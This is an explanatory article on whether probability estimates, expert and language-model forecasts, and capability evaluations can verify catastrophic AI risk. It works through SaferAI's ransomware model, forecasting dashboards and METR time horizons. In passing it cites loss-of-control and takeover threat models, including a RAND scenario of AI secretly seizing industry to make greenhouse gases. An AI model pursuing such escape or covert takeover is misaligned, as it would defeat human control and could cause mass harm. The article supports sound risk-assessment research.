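# Whether Probabilistic Estimates Make Catastrophic AI Risk Verifiable

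## What would count as measuring or verifying a catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass deaths, vast economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess such risks and publish the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law as covering events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The catastrophes that worry assessors most, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control, have not happened, so developers have to assess a new model's risks without past cases to draw on.

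### The accident argument and the usual reply

Many scenarios for an AI catastrophe need a villain, say a terrorist group that gets a model's help with a pathogen. The accident argument needs none:

1. The developer of an advanced AI system cannot verify that the system is safe.
2. Competition rewards early release, so developers release such systems anyway.
3. One of those systems may therefore cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

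The condition in the first premise is called unverifiability, meaning that no available test, proof or record can establish that a system is safe enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the word more broadly in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), for limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states unverifiability as a theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. According to the theorem, no algorithm can certify the safety of highly general systems while making no errors, missing no safe systems and finishing in a practical amount of time. Much of the proof rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property.

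That result is about a universal checker. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle settle the question for one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation may be hopelessly long and the certificate would not cover the system after it modifies itself. A company checking one particular model is in roughly that position, so the theorem alone does not establish the premise.

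The practical reasons for the first premise are better. Developers do not design a modern AI model part by part; they fit billions or trillions of internal values to data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers therefore have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour, and that good behaviour in the laboratory does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. More testing has limited value because, as Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably safe systems* (2023), tests can prove that problems exist but not that there are none. They would rather have a powerful AI write a mathematical proof of safety, which a few hundred lines of simple code could check. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written one for "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro answer that proving properties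 which are easy to specify would already bring large gains. That may be true, but such a proof would still leave open whether the system can cause a catastrophe by some other route. The first premise therefore holds as a claim about what developers can do now.

The second premise is about incentives, and the evidence for it is suggestive. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and their own place in the race, and those who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general appetite for risk alone could not explain the pattern. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decision-making. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 272 experts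 could revise their scores after reading one another's comments, contains opinions from closer to the industry, but these conflict. One comment was that firms would release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for fear of the backlash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all encourage safety. The accident argument is compatible with this evidence because it requires competition to make only some release decisions less safe.

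The usual reply is that the argument sets too strict a standard. Nobody verifies that an aeroplane or a reactor is perfectly safe. Engineers estimate how likely a disaster is, and a regulator checks that the estimate stays below an agreed level. On this view, AI developers should likewise give a probability where they can't give a proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers because there is often nothing else. The engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and when a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is another option with its own risks.

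### What kind of number is it?

Whether a probability can serve as proof depends on what kind of probability it is and what it can be checked against. Verification and validation are two kinds of checking that are easy to confuse. Verification establishes that something meets a stated requirement. For example, an inspector can verify that a beam is as thick as the drawing requires before any car crosses the bridge. Validation compares an estimate, a test or a threshold with what happens in the world, as insurers do when they check a flood model against flood records. A risk estimate can pass every verification, with correct arithmetic and every step of the procedure followed, without ever having been validated.

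Models of catastrophic AI risk are hard to validate for a reason that Jackson and colleagues describe. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly argues that people should not test the extinction hypothesis unless they are already confident that it is false.

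In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability. A car insurer uses observed frequencies, estimating a driver's chance of a crash from how often thousands of similar drivers crashed last year. The estimate might shift by a fifth or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough to price a policy. A newly built bridge has no record, so an engineer uses a model to calculate its chance of collapse from the loads, the wind and the strength of the steel. People trust the result because the parts of the model have been tested many times on other structures. A first-ever event may have neither a record nor a trusted model, which leaves only a degree of belief, a statement of how confident somebody is. Carlsmith's estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is of this third kind.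 It puts the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%, which Carlsmith presents as a current best guess.

The categories overlap in practice. Astronomers estimate the probability of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact by combining thousands of observed small impacts with the physics of large ones. AI risk models also combine probabilities along chains of events into a total, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that where data are lacking, those probabilities come from specialists' judgement. A total built on such inputs is calculated like the bridge engineer's, but it is largely a degree of belief. The model's structure is useful because it shows where each judgement enters, though it does not turn the judgements into measurements.

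A single percentage can also obscure whether a risk comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per release. If it means that each release independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases carry a combined risk of almost 10%. If it means there is a 1% chance that it has fundamentally misunderstood its models in a way that would make any release disastrous, ten releases still carry a risk of 1%, and targeted research might settle the question before the first release. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to lack of knowledge. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a more basic problem, because nobody can list all the catastrophes that would need a probability.

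An agreed threshold can limit either risk or capability. A risk threshold is a level of probable or expected harm above which an activity is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. How much harm follows from an ability depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves, so Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and never as its output. A developer that reports a model as "below threshold" may therefore not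 have estimated its risk.

### Two answers

People who favour estimates say that even a rough number makes an unverifiable risk more tractable. To produce one, an assessor has to write down the steps by which a model's abilities would lead to harm, and others can then challenge each step. Jackson and colleagues think this work is useful even before anyone assigns a probability, because it exposes assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. Assessors can also revise a number after a new test or incident, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significant risk". Carlsmith gives numbers to make disagreement productive. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities about AI progress also makes people accountable, because others can check how accurate their forecasts were.

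Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that without a record of similar events or a reliable theory, a forecaster is guessing, and the decimal point makes the guess seem more authoritative than it is. They also don't think that scoring forecasters on past predictions will help for catastrophic risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. A good record on elections or chip production is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone exaggerates tiny risks.

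The two camps are partly talking about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on headline forecasts of human extinction, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. Most of the risk modellers' work concerns narrower scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, where some of the steps leave evidence. The two camps still disagree, and a distinction in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) helps to show where. A risk estimate can be valid because it is close to the true risk or, in a weaker sense, because it accurately describes the assessor's uncertainty. Stating assumptions openly and revising estimates regularly support the weaker kind of validity. A rule that permits release whenever the estimate falls below a limit needs the stronger kind, and openness about assumptions cannot establish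 that without some check against outcomes.

### Four checks

Whether an estimate counts as measuring or verifying a risk therefore depends on how closely it is tied to evidence and on what people do with it. The four checks below are original to this reference, and later sections apply them to AI, aviation and nuclear power.

1. Could evidence available before a catastrophe show the number wrong?
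2. Do independent assessors with the same evidence land close together?
3. Does the range include the known gaps in the model?
4. Would a different number change the decision?

Years without an accident are a poor test of an estimate for a rare event. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant whose assessors predict one accident in a million years. If they are right, the chance of an accident-free forty-year life is 99.996%. If the true rate is a hundred times higher, the chance is still 99.6%, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two. An estimate is easier to test when it also implies something about more frequent events, such as near misses or the failure of a single safeguard, because those can show sooner that it is wrong.

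Agreement between assessors is a weak test, since people with the same training can share the same mistake, but even experienced industries have failed it. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants from the same source data, each using a method of its choice. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill civilians commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) mentions a study in which changing the wording of the question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. Those graduates were not risk assessors, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any number that rests on judgement alone.

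An estimate's range cannot cover risks nobody has thought of, so assessors can fairly be asked to account only for the gaps they already know about. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suspected that many current methods give a lower bound, because they add up only the scenarios somebody chose to model. Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the next. When three steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is one in a thousand if they are independent, and one in ten if they succeed or fail together. Finally, an estimate holds only if its argument is correct, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg stress in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

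How accurate a number has to be depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues give the example of a limit of one dangerous fault per million flight hours. An estimate of 0.8 supports approval only if its error is smaller than 0.2, but an estimate a thousand times below the limit could be badly wrong and still support the same choice. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, wants the analysis kept independent of the decision maker's preferences, while the decision has to reflect that person's attitude to risk. Competition can distort that attitude. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot bear to fall behind a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. A better estimate will not make anybody safer if a developer would release its model as readily at a risk of one in ten as at one in ten thousand.

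## How are probabilities of AI catastrophe produced?

Assessors estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in two main ways. Some split one route to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Others ask people, and lately AI models, how likely the whole event is. The first method takes weeks or months but leaves a record of the reasoning that critics can follow. The second is much quicker and works for any event that somebody can define, but most of the forecaster's reasoning goes unrecorded.

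### Building an estimate from parts

The most detailed public example of the first approach comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. Jackson and colleagues identify SaferAI's method as one of two that the field can build on. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of these attacks fall well short of a catastrophe, but cybercrime is a sensible area for testing the method because data on past attacks are available.

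The procedure starts with a scenario, which combines an attacker, a target and a way in. Existing lists of each would give 560 combinations. The team kept nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to get easier with AI. In one, criminal gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

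The next step is to split the yearly damage into risk factors:

yearly damage = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that its stages succeed. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and keep those that must succeed for the whole attack to work, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Each stage's probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded.

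The next step is to estimate a baseline, the damage the gangs would do without useful AI. This estimate draws on crime statistics, industry surveys and a good deal of judgement. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues assume that 700 groups rent ransomware from its makers and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They then assume that 40% of the gangs pick companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs. The 29% comes from a survey of victims. For the share that both steal and encrypt, published figures on how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%. Using 80% instead of 40% for that share would double both the number of gangs and the total damage.

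With 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage each time, the baseline comes to $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues checked this baseline against outside data. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned what the gangs in their model earn, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. They also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent, and the reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is thin evidence, but the result suggests that review can catch a bad baseline number.

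AI enters at the fourth step, when the team chooses an indicator of what a model can do. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team pairs each risk factor with one benchmark. They use BountyBench to help estimate the chance of getting in and the number of gangs, and Cybench to help estimate the size of the ransom, although they doubt that either benchmark has much to do with ransom payments.

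No data connect a benchmark score to a number of gangs, so somebody has to guess the uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available. SaferAI uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and that the gang had full use of that model, and then estimated the value of a given factor. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed one another's answers in a workshop and estimated again.

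Each expert made 50 such judgements per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. SaferAI estimates that this single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They ran the ransomware scenario both ways to compare the two methods.

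The last step combines the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score affects every stage of the attack, and each stage depends on the one before. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The results of 100,000 rounds form a distribution whose spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors, but not random variation from year to year.

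### What the ransomware model produced

The simulated experts' answers led to these totals for yearly damage:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the late-2025 models, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The first row can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline, so the $1 million difference between them doesn't measure the damage AI added. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the table gives the peak of a lopsided distribution. Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

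In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, and that alone lowers an average. A quirk in how the language model expresses uncertainty may therefore have helped determine whether AI appeared to increase or reduce a risk.

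The nine human experts expected much larger increases in ransomware damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. So the totals in the table may well be too low, judging by the human estimates. But one human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

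Changing who answers the questions can therefore move the total more than changing the AI does. In the table, going from late-2025 models to one that solves everything only doubles the most likely figure. The estimates thus do poorly on the second of the four checks, whether assessors with the same evidence reach similar answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the risk models for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack stops the most criminals. According to SaferAI's human experts, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for gangs without AI, but a smaller one for gangs with late-2025 AI. A company could use that comparison to decide what to defend first, even if the total were off by a factor of ten.

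### Why the range gets so wide

An invented example with rounder numbers shows how moderate doubts about the factors become a large doubt about the total. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of each factor to within a doubling or a halving:

| Factor (invented numbers) | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
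| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Yearly damage | $3.1 million | $50 million | $800 million |

Each factor's high value is four times its low value, but the highest total is 256 times the lowest. Even if the assessor's view of each factor stays the same, the plausible range for the total depends on whether the errors are connected. If they are independent, they will seldom all be in the same direction. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve when counted in doublings, the 90% range for the total then shrinks to between $12.5 million and $200 million, a factor of 16. If the errors move together, because the assessor has underestimated criminals in general, the range is the full factor of 256.

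SaferAI's calculation only partly links the factors. It draws all of them from one expert at a time, so a generally pessimistic expert's outlook affects every factor, and the benchmark score also links them. Otherwise, it treats the factors as independent. In particular, the number of gangs doesn't depend on the chance of success, although a more profitable crime should attract more criminals.

Some of the other simplifications raise the estimate and others lower it. The models hold defences fixed, although companies might use AI to protect themselves or spend more on security as losses mount. They also assume that criminals get full use of the AI, whatever safeguards its developer has built in. Both assumptions make the estimate too high. Two other simplifications tend to make it too low. The network doesn't account for routes to success that are missing from it, and because the experts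 gave ranges for average damage, a rare attack with enormous costs probably gets too little weight. Nobody knows which of these errors is the largest, so the totals can't safely be treated as an upper or lower bound.

Incident data could help, but SaferAI had not yet checked its totals against any when it published them. As an example of a failed check, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a model that predicts ten times the damage while actual losses stay flat from year to year. An estimate that can fail such a check has an advantage over a phrase like "significant risk", but the check requires loss figures good enough to show the change. Earlier estimates of cybercrime damage, which Lukosiute (2026) set out to narrow in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, ranged over several orders of magnitude, so a tenfold rise could go unnoticed.

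Extending the method from ransomware to catastrophe is harder still. SaferAI could estimate AI's effect on ransomware as a change to something that already happens. Murray and colleagues note that for an attack nobody has yet tried, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero. Multiplying them still gives zero, so experts would have to choose the absolute values themselves. Accidents in which people lose control of an AI system can't happen without AI, so they have no baseline either. The baseline was the best-supported part of the ransomware estimate, and it is missing for many of the events that worry people most.

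### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that splitting the estimate into so many parts improves it. Roger would rather show cybersecurity experts the new AI model, describe what it can do and ask for the median annual damage. The experts could then use evidence beyond two benchmark scores. They could also account for effects that the network leaves out, such as attacks multiplying when they become profitable and the easiest targets running out.

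Roger also objects to one of SaferAI's reasons for asking narrow questions, that experts reach a consensus on them more easily. If experts agree on every narrow answer but still disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. Asking only the narrow questions hides that disagreement, because the organisers choose how to combine the answers and most of the experts might reject their choice.

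SaferAI replies that broad questions hide disagreement too. Its experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, and two people who estimate total damage may have different attacks in mind. With an explicit network, everyone considers the same attack, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimates. The network also shows how much each stage contributes to the total. SaferAI's researchers cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question led to better estimates, though they admit that these studies are old and may not apply to their kind of model. They also concede that combining the separate estimates may lose the accuracy gained by splitting the question, and that the approach's biggest drawback is probably its static picture of attackers and defenders.

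*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* had already acknowledged part of Roger's case. Splitting a risk into finer pieces excludes more of the real-world routes to harm, and experts who imagine different mechanisms for different pieces can produce a total that doesn't describe any coherent attack. Roger wants experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if necessary, because that makes an estimate easier to audit, but rejects deriving the total mechanically from the parts.

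The obvious test is to ask the same experts both ways and find out why their answers differ. SaferAI would like to do this but has lacked the money and the experts' time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, does part of it. It combines a model of attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage with a pilot survey that asked experts and forecasters about the outcome itself. The respondents considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite hacking tools. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The report concludes from the model and the survey together that such tools would plausibly add billions of dollars of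 worm damage a year. But the survey drew on an interim version of the same report, so the two methods are not independent checks on each other.

For now, Roger's objection holds for totals. A network is useful for showing why two people disagree about a stage, but when they disagree about the network itself, the assessor needs to build more than one, or at least ask the experts what they think of the total.

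### Asking for the probability directly

Direct forecasting has the opposite profile, with few visible assumptions and a clear final number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of such numbers. One comes from a panel of experts whom the institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The other comes from a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which went online in September 2026 and shows the median forecast of four leading language models. The institute contrasts these with the 25% that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* led to much higher probabilities than the institute's panel, but for a different sort of event:

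| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, language models | The same event, in similar wording | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei | "Doom", which the institute takes to mean human extinction | 25% within the next few decades |
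| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Harm such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, for each of 24 kinds of AI risk | At least 10% within five years for 18 of the 24 |

The first and last rows are compatible. The first definition requires the deaths of ten per cent of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, while a financial loss with no deaths could satisfy the last. An expert could give 0.3% to the first and 10% to the last without contradiction.

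Amodei's figure is harder to interpret. Axios reported it in September 2025 as a "p(doom)", the informal term for someone's probability that AI leads to disaster, where "disaster" can mean anything from extinction to a lasting loss of human control. If Amodei meant extinction, his probability for the panel's event would have to be at least 25%, because extinction would also count as a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. That is more than twelve times the panel's figure for 2050. If he also counted futures in which people survive but lose control of their fate, part of the gap comes from answering a different question. The institute's dashboard avoids this ambiguity by asking about such disempowerment separately.

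Forecasters can still disagree when they use the same definition. On the dashboard's catastrophe question for 2050, the four language models' forecasts run from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median of 6% is three times the expert panel's figure. We can't tell from these numbers whether the language models' forecasts draw on information the experts lack. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts can give too much weight to a recent, heavily publicised failure. Language models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes as each other.

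### What a track record can show

The institute takes the language models seriously mainly because of their record. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional history of accurate predictions, on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. This is good evidence of skill on the kinds of questions in the test. Whether that skill extends to forecasting a catastrophe by 2050 depends on what it consists of.

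A forecaster estimating whether inflation will be above 3% next month can use data from hundreds of earlier months to see how much inflation usually moves, and recent news to judge its likely direction. The forecaster also sees the result within weeks and can learn from mistakes. Forecasters of the first AI catastrophe have none of these advantages, and those who are wrong about 2050 will find out too late to improve their forecasts.

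Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is also much easier to check for common events. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen, and 60 would indicate poor calibration. If the forecaster gives 0.3% to each, the expected number is less than one. Even if the true rate were three times higher, usually only one or two would happen. Checking such small probabilities would take thousands of comparable events, and no such set exists for global catastrophes. This problem adds to the weakness of scoring rules that Narayanan and Kapoor identified.

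Forecasters can partly get around the problem by predicting things that happen sooner. The dashboard's language models forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, will be 176 on March 10, 2027. Anyone will be able to check that forecast. The models' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI improves faster than they forecast. A correct index forecast would support the models' predictions about the pace of AI progress, but it wouldn't test whether faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe by that factor.

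### Should policy rest on such forecasts?

Besides objecting to the inaccuracy of these estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that somebody else's degree of belief is not such a reason. A better track record for forecasters on everyday questions would not fully answer this second objection, because citizens could still ask why skill at predicting elections should settle how a government treats an unprecedented technology.

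An essay in the Breakthrough Journal criticizes the p(doom) debate for a different reason. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers on predictions of environmental disaster. From that work they learned to examine the path to a catastrophe and the assumptions and arithmetic behind any precise-looking claim. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. They worry that the focus on extinction distracts from misuse by criminals and governments.

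One of the essay's examples is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not build more warheads. The question is fair, and it shows that a verdict or percentage can depend heavily on an unstated assumption about AI's abilities.

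This criticism applies much more to bare p(doom) figures than to SaferAI's kind of model, which spells out the path and the arithmetic. But according to the essay, new risks also usually look a lot like old ones, and SaferAI's method is weak on this point because it favours attacks with precedents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes that this could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-written worm, but defends the choice because such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This defence is weaker for longer forecasts.

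The forecasters reply that people already argue from wildly different probabilities, and that systematic forecasts are better than whatever figure an executive happens to mention. The Forecasting Research Institute offers its dashboard as one input into that debate. The dashboard uses the same questions each time, covers many deadlines and levels of harm, and shows when the forecasts change. This argument is persuasive as a case for collecting forecasts, because a change from one month to the next may be informative even if the probabilities themselves are wrong.

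The case for tying a rule to the level of the probability is much weaker. The forecasts cover everything the world's AI developers will do by some date, so a company cannot use them to work out how much risk one release would add. Even for a rule about AI development as a whole, a lot depends on the limit. Suppose a government decided to act if the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 exceeded 1%. The estimates from the expert panel and all four language models are above that, so their disagreement would not affect the decision, although they could all be wrong. With a 5% limit, the government would act on the dashboard's estimate of 6% but not on the panel's 2%. It would have to choose which to believe, and neither group has a record on events of this kind.

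## What do capability evaluations and their thresholds establish?

Companies judge a single release by running capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, and comparing the results with their capability thresholds. Inferring harm from a score requires assuming that the score is accurate, that the test brought out the model's full ability, and that people could use that ability to cause real damage. The score's error bar covers some of the errors in this process but leaves out several of the largest.

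### How precise is a score?

Much of the debate about AI progress relies on a score from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a person, and runs AI models on them. Models tend to solve the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as the human time rises:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × log(human time)

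A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% success rate. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours.

The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher. With a horizon of 5.3 hours, the model would fail most tasks that fill an eight-hour day, while with a horizon of 66 hours it would solve half of the tasks that take more than a week and a half of full-time work. A company that had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could not determine from this result whether to add them.

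One cause is sampling error, because the test contains few very long tasks. If a model solves 5 out of 10 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 19% to 81%. If it solves 50 out of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. The times humans need for long tasks are also often guesses. If every guess is half the true time, the estimated horizon is also half what it should be, and running the model more often would not reveal the mistake.

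The other cause is saturation, when models solve nearly every task in a test. With so few failures, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of the hardest tasks or lies beyond all of them. In August 2026, Anthropic lowered its confidence that its models were below its threshold for automated research, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, according to a news report on the trading site Webull. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update on public models, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. A test with a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as models improve, so it may be least useful when they are close to a threshold.

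The time-horizon scale can also misrepresent how much a model has improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending a straight trend line to predict when a model will cross a threshold relies on an assumption about how difficulty rises with human time, and this relationship is least certain for the longest tasks.

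METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and new testing software, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This is reassuring about the arithmetic and the choice of tasks. But wide intervals make such agreement more likely, and the new estimates rest on the same assumption as the old ones, that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI.

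### Did the test bring out the model's best?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training, or with more effort from the tester. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on prompting, connected tools and surrounding software. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too if the tester gave up too early. This is a problem when testing for dangerous abilities, because a company wants to rely on failures as evidence that its model lacks them.

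A model's success rate per attempt can be accurate and still understate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. Suppose a model breaks into a test server on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so an attacker who can try ten times would get in about 89% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, which makes the gain from repetition smaller. The gain would also be smaller in a biology laboratory, where a single attempt can take weeks.

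The size of the gap for today's models is much less clear. A comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR tried replacing its own scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and correct its mistakes, with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found no significant difference. So METR's usual set-up probably wasn't missing an easy improvement. But the comparison is weak evidence of what a determined team could achieve with months of specialised work or far more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford roughly estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as outsiders do, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors). If that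 is even roughly right, outside testers see what models can do with only a fraction of the computing power their makers can use.

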